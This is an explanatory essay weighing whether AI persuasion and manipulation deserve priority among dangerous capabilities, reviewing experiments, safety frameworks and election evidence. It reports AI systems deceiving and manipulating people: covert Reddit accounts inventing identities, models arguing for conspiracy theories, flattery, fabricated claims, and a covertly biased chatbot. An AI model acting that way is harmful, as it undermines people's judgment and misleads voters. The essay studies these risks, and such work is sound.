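# Whether AI persuasion and manipulation deserve priority among dangerous capabilities

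## What persuasion, manipulation and dangerous capability mean

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, chiefly chatbots, to change what people believe, want or do. Companies that build the most capable models test them before release for a few abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and some governments run their own tests. Close testing takes money, time and specialists, so the list stays short. Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped treating persuasion as one of its main risk categories in April 2025, while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its own list that September. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team dedicated to the subject. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence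 people?* (2026) reports that the team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants.

### Giving reasons and getting round them

People use "persuasion" to mean different things. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses it narrowly, to mean changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation, on this account, uses deception to keep people from inspecting the reasons.

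*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies influence differently. It sets aside coercion (irresistible threats or incentives) and exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances), and uses "persuasion" for influence that a person can at least in theory resist. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot's output is rational persuasion if it is likely to change someone's mind or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulation if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to damage the person's own decision-making.

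Simon treats manipulation as the opposite of persuasion, while El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a kind of persuasion. This is mostly a difference in terminology. More substantially, Simon ties manipulation to deception, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues also count influence that plants no false belief, such as working on someone's guilt until they give in. The wider definition seems better, since fear and pressure can defeat a person's judgment as surely as lies can. Persuasion, then, is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. In the narrow sense, it means doing so with reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for instance by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness.

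Whether influence is manipulative is separate from whether the person ends up better off. El-Sayed and colleagues call the damage that manipulation does to someone's autonomy a process harm, and any bad results of the changed mind an outcome harm. Either can occur without the other. A sound argument for a nutritious meal can lead someone to serve it to a child who, unknown to them, is allergic to an ingredient. And a chatbot might manipulate a smoker into quitting by frightening them with invented statistics. Google DeepMind's later public account, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), doesn't separate the two harms. It contrasts a model whose facts lead to a healthier decision with one that uses fear to push someone into an unhealthy decision. This leaves out cases like the two above, and anyone designing a test for harmful manipulation has to decide how to treat them.

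Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, uses "persuasion" far more broadly. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) counts any directed shifting of beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity that aims to get people to do what the persuader wants. This includes relationship-building, mass campaigns, the invention of new ideologies and, explicitly, deception. A later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), adds changing what people expect of one another. For example, if each general comes to believe that all the others support a coup, it may go ahead even though nobody has heard an argument for it. Linch excludes only crude methods, such as a robot pointing a gun.

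As Linch points out, the laboratory results mostly concern changes of attitude within a single text conversation, which is a small part of what persuasion and manipulation cover. A strong result in these experiments is weak evidence that a model could win someone's trust over a year or build a movement.

### Four cases on the line

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. How clearly the two can be separated depends a good deal on the case.

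A chatbot that argues someone out of a false belief with true evidence, as GPT-4 did in experiments on conspiracy theories, is using persuasion in the narrow sense by any definition. The person can check each claim and keep the old belief if the evidence fails to convince. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that people take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Someone who is convinced by the number of facts, without weighing any of them, has followed a mental shortcut. The same true message could therefore be rational persuasion for a careful reader and something closer to manipulation for a tired one. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly count arguments in jargon the listener cannot follow as disguised manipulation.

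A chatbot that tells only the truths that favour its side is the hardest case to classify. The listener can check each claim and find it true, but cannot check what the chatbot left out. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking and place it in the middle of their ranking of risk. Barristers do the same thing, but few people call it manipulation, because the jury knows whose side each barrister is on and hears from the other side too. Whether the chatbot is manipulating the listener therefore depends largely on whether the listener knows that it is arguing for one side. This matters because experimenters typically assign a model its position in advance and instruct it to win people over.

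A chatbot that invents a personal history is a much clearer case of manipulation. In a covert experiment on Reddit, AI accounts adopted false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor, claiming expertise that readers could not check. Even if the arguments were good, readers gave them weight for a false reason. El-Sayed and colleagues put this kind of deception in their highest band of risk.

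Flattery can influence someone without any false statement about the subject being discussed. A chatbot that praises the user's judgment and agrees with the user's views becomes easier to trust, which makes the user easier to influence later. El-Sayed and colleagues give trust-building a middling rank, since people also accept good arguments more readily from someone they trust. One definition they quote requires manipulation to be intentional and covert, but a model that learned to flatter in training, because people rated agreeable answers highly, may intend nothing. Their own definition depends only on how an output is likely to work on the person, so it covers flattery with or without intent. That looks like the right choice for machines, because it is much harder to tell whether a language model intends anything than whether its praise made someone easier to influence.

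### How researchers measure persuasion

How well an argument works depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the context in which they read it, as an AISI researcher explained in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. Researchers therefore prefer to test a model's arguments on people in randomised trials, much like those for a new drug, rather than rely on software to grade them.

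In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant rated agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned participants to an AI or human persuader, with whom they exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the same proposal again. Others, called an active control group, talked with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic instead. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later gap between them, if it is too large for chance, comes from the conversation. The neutral chat is there because people may change their rating simply because they spent a quarter of an hour with a friendly chatbot or were asked the same question twice.

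The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average opinions after the conversation, in percentage points. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people rate a proposal for free bus travel, and both groups start with an average of 40. Afterwards the 500 who talked with the persuading chatbot average 52, and the 500 who talked about gardening average 43. The effect is

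52 − 43 = 9 percentage points.

The effect is 9 points rather than 12, because the gardeners also drifted upwards by 3 despite hearing nothing about buses. This is an average, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or one person in five may have moved by 45 and the rest not at all. To measure how many people changed sides, researchers compare the share of supporters in each group, but confusingly they give that difference in percentage points too. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

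Some studies instead give effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the ratings of free bus travel have a standard deviation of 30, the effect above is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3 standard deviations. If people had mostly agreed beforehand, and the standard deviation were 15, the same 9 points would be 0.6 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare a study that used a 0-to-100 scale with one that offered seven boxes to tick, but an effect can look large merely because opinions started close together.

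Neither unit separates persuasion from manipulation, since a nine-point change counts the same whether the model used true evidence or a made-up life story. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) asks both which strategies are effective and when the change they produce is rational. A before-and-after rating measures only effectiveness. As King describes, Google DeepMind's researchers therefore measured both efficacy, which is whether the model changes minds, and propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. They counted these tactics in the transcripts, both when they had told the model to manipulate and when they had not.

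### Dangerous capabilities and safety frameworks

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not it has done so. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems. Persuasion and manipulation share one entry, which describes a model that is good at shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and can get them to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts. Deception and political strategy have separate entries, so what Linch calls persuasion falls under at least three of the nine.

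Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Separate tests assess whether the model is inclined to do harm. Explosives in a warehouse are dangerous in much the same sense. Persuasion could therefore be a dangerous capability even if no chatbot has ever swung an election, and an impressive laboratory result does not prove that harm has occurred.

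Whether persuasion counts as an extreme risk depends heavily on how "extreme" is defined. Shevlane and colleagues included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but also grave disruption of the social and political order, such as a significant decline in the quality of public discourse. Persuasion fits that last criterion far more easily than it fits a count of deaths. But they excluded what they call structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. A gradual decline in public debate caused by millions of chatbots looks much like a structural risk, so persuasion has arguably been an awkward fit for the list of dangerous capabilities from the start.

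A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had become its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards this required. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which King calls exploratory.

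*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework and put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Even testing for persuasion is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues needed 6,923 participants for their four experiments and paid professional canvassers £140 an hour to compete with the models. Money and attention spent on one capability are not available for another, so it matters which capabilities are on the list.

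### The argument for priority

The case for ranking persuasion and manipulation among the top risks, of which Linch defends a version centred on AI takeover, comes down to three premises:

1. AI systems persuade better than people do.
2. This advantage carries over from experiments to the world, including elections and daily life.
3. The resulting harm is grave enough, and new enough, to stand beside biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.

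Developers and governments should count persuasion and manipulation among the few dangerous capabilities they test for closely and guard against.

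## Whether AI persuades better than people do

Many experiments show that chatbots change minds. The first premise is that AI does this better than people do, and testing that directly requires giving human persuaders the same task and the same kind of listener. An early experiment of this kind, from 2024, seemed to show that AI's advantage came from having information about the person it was talking to.

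### Fitting the message to the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for ten-minute written debates against either another participant or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A computer assigned the topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the side each debater argued. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

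With those data, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would move towards their opponent's view by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no data. Evenly matched persuaders would each have 1 to 1 odds of outdoing the other, and raising those odds by 81.2% makes them about 1.81 to 1, so GPT-4 did better in roughly 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had nearly the same increase in odds from 820 participants. Without the data, the increase was only 21.9%, which could easily be chance.

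The human opponents were easy to outperform. They were ordinary participants, and people who debated them tended to become more attached to the side they had argued. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which later results suggest was a serious handicap.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found by contrast that using personal data did not reliably make messages more persuasive. They tested microtargeting, which means fitting a message to its reader's traits. Their 8,587 American participants read either one message of about 200 words on one of four political issues or no message. GPT-4 fitted some messages to between one and nine of the reader's attributes, such as religion or party, and wrote other, generic messages. The fitted messages moved opinion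 by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages fitted to the wrong attributes moved opinion by 3.12 points, which was not reliably less than the effect of correctly fitted messages.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates what the data added. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in their *Author Correction* (2026) they fixed a calculation error and got P = 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Their experiment was too small to show whether the data helped. The format could also explain why the results differ. In a live debate, a persuader can use personal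 data to answer objections as they arise, whereas a single message has to anticipate them. Hackenburg and Margetts themselves suggested that personal data might help more in dialogue.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then tested personal data in conversation in a much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They gave some chatbots the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on demographic and political details as well. Averaged across methods, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than one point. So microtargeting adds little even in dialogue, at least with data of this sort.

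Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), however, found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, across studies with 1,788 participants. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring messages than age or party. Still, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from either customised or interactive messages. The best estimate for now is that personal data make messages slightly more persuasive. None of these experiments gave a model months of someone's private conversations, which a chatbot with a long memory might have.

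### Facts in bulk

Evidence, or what looks like evidence, seems to matter much more. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people for three turns about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. As Linch points out, no human persuader attempted the same task, so the experiment isn't evidence that GPT-4 Turbo did better than a person would have. But the effect was far larger than in earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs.

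This kind of argument also increases belief in falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. The ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively. However, very large shifts, of 40 points or more, were more common when the model argued against the theory (16% of people) than when it argued for it (7%).

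Developers can widen the advantage that debunking conspiracies has over promoting them. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them held at 11.0. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what drives such effects by varying many features of the persuader. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. These conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training predicted a gain of only 1.59 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size but with different post-training (the later stage in which developers shape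 how a model behaves), differed by 3.50 points.

The researchers also built a system to make chatbots more persuasive. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, scored the drafts, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive model therefore doesn't need the biggest one or permission from the company that makes it.

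The most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tried was telling the model to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling was less effective, and some techniques from the study of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, was strongly correlated with persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

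When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a by-product of the instruction rather than the source of its persuasive effect, because telling a model to fabricate produced more falsehoods but no more persuasion. A model that must keep producing facts may run short of true ones.

This is strong evidence, but the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of facts, so something else about fact-heavy conversations might explain part of the effect. The instruction also doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same wording and found that it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and made little difference to the other models in that experiment.

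Studies of elections have found similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports a shift of around ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that factual information was among the best predictors of success out of 27 strategies, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on hiding this.

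### Parity, then a lead over advertisements

None of this yet shows that AI persuades better than people do, and at the end of 2025 the pooled evidence suggested that the two were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between models and humans of 0.02 standard deviations. But the individual results varied a good deal. The model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of that variation, though with only seven studies this explanation is shaky. An average across such different set-ups is a poor guide to how well the best model can persuade in the format that suits it best.

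Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in two experiments involving 19,145 people and seven recent models. Chatbots raised the share of people who favoured cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. A technical fault had blanked out the minimum wage video, so the 5.9 comes from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the samples. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

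Comparing the chatbots with the video can help a campaign decide what to buy, but it is not a fair test of whether AI persuades better than people do. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns and could reply to what people said, while the video could do neither. A fair test would compare the chatbots with people, preferably skilled persuaders, who also converse by text.

### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

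Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran that test between October 2025 and May 2026, using 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, the human persuaders and several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, argued for the same ten British policy proposals. Listeners didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

AI was more persuasive than each of the three groups of skilled people the researchers recruited. The first was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, selected through a four-round tournament. The second was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The third was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically tried to persuade people in around 10,000 conversations over their careers.

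| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. AI also led on all ten issues, and it changed the minds of 48% of the people who had started out opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

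The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

When researchers held some of the models to human length and speed, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. In the first experiment, the debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Delaying a reply is easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the word target every day to bring the overall average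 to the intended length.

This result explains much of the lead. When limited to human length and speed, the same models argued about as well as a coached champion, so their advantage came from how much they could tell the listener. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

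The test can't isolate the effect of facts, because it changed length and speed together, and a shorter message also has less room for explanation. But when the researchers included both words and claims in one statistical model, claims were more closely tied to persuasion. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and listeners who heard a larger share of false ones were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Listeners need time and knowledge to inspect a reason, in the sense of narrow persuasion, and they have little of either when they hear 37 claims in 15 minutes.

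Chatbots in ordinary use also write at full speed, so the lead matters even if it comes from typing speed. But the finding suggests that the lead might shrink in other settings. The experimenters had disabled copying and pasting, so a campaigner with prepared answers could do better than these debaters did. Speech, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test, could matter even more. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a person can say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds that a debater took to type 54. A talking machine gains far less from composing instantly, because the listener still has to hear it out.

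### Pennies for charity

People give up nothing by changing a rating on a scale, and an earlier study of political actions had found that effects on attitudes need not carry over to behaviour. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

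Linch objects that the study overstates this result, because donations of fractions of a pound may not generalise to real decisions about giving. That seems right about the headline ratio, since people give away pennies they have just been handed more easily than they commit to a regular payment from their own bank account. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. But the objection doesn't undermine the comparison between the AI and the canvassers, because both were asking for the same pennies. The AI raised 14.7 pence more, and that estimate is much more precise. A better objection might be that the researchers had told the AI to use a strategy that had done well in earlier research, showing people what their donation would achieve, while the canvassers had to do their usual job without being seen or heard.

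AI's lead over human persuaders also shrinks over time. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone who had taken part. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. When the charity participants received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

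How far the first premise holds depends on how broadly one defines "persuade". Linch, who uses the word very broadly, puts current AI between the median person and the median professional, a lower estimate than these experiments alone would suggest. The experiments used paid volunteers as listeners and strangers as persuaders, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a trusted friend or a politician in a crowded room. On a narrower definition, the premise holds for text conversations that the listener has agreed to have. In those, AI outperformed stronger human persuaders than most sceptics could have asked for.

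## Whether experimental effects carry over to elections and daily life

Researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot, but people are rarely paid to do so outside experiments. The second premise, that AI's advantage carries over to the world, therefore depends on how often people hear from an AI persuader they never agreed to hear and how they respond to it.

### Open vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought. He reasons that if listening to others had usually left people worse off, they would have evolved to stop listening, so communication could last only if listeners could tell useful messages from harmful ones. Mercier calls the mental habits that do this open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker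 is competent and has a motive to mislead them. The vigilance is "open" because a good argument or a trustworthy source can persuade people to accept something they would otherwise reject. Mercier also argues that propaganda and campaign advertising mostly fail to change minds and work best on people who already lean toward the message.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this view to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) and argued that the fears were overblown. AI makes false stories easier to produce, but such stories were already plentiful, and their reach depends mainly on how many people want them. People who want them accept crude fakes, so better fakes add little. This is a good argument about articles and images that people scroll past, but it applies less to a chatbot that answers someone's objections for ten minutes.

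Mercier's theory predicts that people will yield to good arguments, so chatbots that persuade with facts don't refute it. *Just the Facts* (2026) closely fits that prediction. Chatbots told to argue against conspiracy theories without evidence or reasoned counterarguments changed beliefs far less than the others. Chatbots that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as those trying to persuade.

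False arguments are a bigger problem for the theory. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it lowered it, which is not what one would expect if listeners were vigilant. Mercier's defenders could reply that nobody can check dozens of claims during a chat, and that vigilance needs time and other people. Some of the same results support that reply. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. And when participants wrote mock social media posts, the debunking conversations had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while the conversations promoting a conspiracy had little effect, even though they had somewhat raised belief in it.

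### Attention, trust and rival messages

Simon thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that people in experiments volunteer their attention to long, dense conversations, trust the AI by default, and probably don't hold their views very strongly if they are willing to take part. The point about attention is hard to dispute, but the claim about weakly held views is the weakest of the three, because chatbots have also shifted people's views on conspiracy theories they believed.

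Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how much it costs to get people to talk with a chatbot about politics. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to do so, and one version offered $1. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 wrote at least two messages, or less than 1%. They also priced conversations on Prolific, where people take surveys for money. They then divided the cost of each conversation by a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, taken from their own survey experiment.

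| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through ordinary Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Video ad on YouTube that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Simon gives the published range for chatbots as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. Their apparent cost advantage over the usual methods depends almost entirely on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect in the real world and that a video keeps 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate among 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. Newer models are more persuasive, which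 lowers the cost of using a chatbot, but hardly by enough to close that gap.

Scale is another difficulty. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta offer to 130 million adults might yield 57,000 votes. The researchers consider this a possible upper bound, because a university's name on the advertisement probably helped.

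Once a conversation starts, people seem to resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. This may not hold for politics. Tomaino's example is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and when Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue about immigration, it was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

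People become resistant again when they suspect political bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning cut the average change of opinion by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warned participants also wrote more and argued harder.

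Merely knowing that a chatbot intends to persuade seems to matter less. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was not detectably weaker on a group who knew this in advance, although *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gives some protection on political topics. People may react most to whose side the chatbot is on. In a campaign, opponents will be keen to tell them, and will also make arguments of their own. Experiments typically leave out both kinds of rival message. Still, more than two-thirds of ChatGPT's effect survived the strongest warning, so distrust weakens a chatbot's influence but does not eliminate it.

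Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments make exposure to the AI mandatory and so don't address whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. This matters to campaigns because voters who resent the outreach can turn against the campaign as well as end the chat.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of whether experimental effects carry over to daily life. In this field experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

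Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

The open conversation shows that a chatbot could change participants' opinions on this policy, so fixed opinions don't explain the covert version's small effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow it. The covert effect may therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36. That rules out the simplest form of a popular fear, that a company could slightly bias its chatbot and change its users' politics within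 weeks.

Two things could explain the weak effect. People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, in which case it had few chances to argue. Or covert arguments may be weak even when there is a chance to make them, because they have to fit inside an answer to some other question. If the first explanation is right, a covert chatbot could be much more persuasive on subjects that people raise often, such as their health, money or marriage. Timing may also have widened the gap between the covert and open effects. The open conversation came after the eight weeks and was presumably fresh in people's minds, whereas the effect of earlier covert arguments may have faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

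Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for the average user, but some people do ask a chatbot to argue a political question with them, and experiments with openly persuasive conversations are the better guide to how they would be affected. A small average effect can also be harmful. If the 1-point effect is real, it would move 100,000 of 10 million users in whatever direction the chatbot's owner chose.

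### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, and opinions are a poor guide to that. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had leading models talk with 14,779 British adults for about seven minutes each. Each conversation was about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

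These are large effects, but the models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation between the two effects (0.05), though with so few combinations the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The second experiment also suggests that the two effects differ, because supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques).

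The researchers' further analysis suggests why. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Campaigners call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Open vigilance offers little protection against mobilisation, because a supporter who is nudged into acting has no false claim to reject. A chatbot might therefore affect an election by getting one side's supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind.

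These results may not carry over to elections and daily life, because the participants were a paid, captive audience and signing a petition takes almost no effort. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is getting people to engage at all, rather than finding the right technique.

### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI were so persuasive, its effects should be visible. His main evidence that they aren't is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, Republicans did about 90% of the spending, and Republicans lost heavily. The campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective. The polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful AI messaging should have helped Republicans beat their polls.

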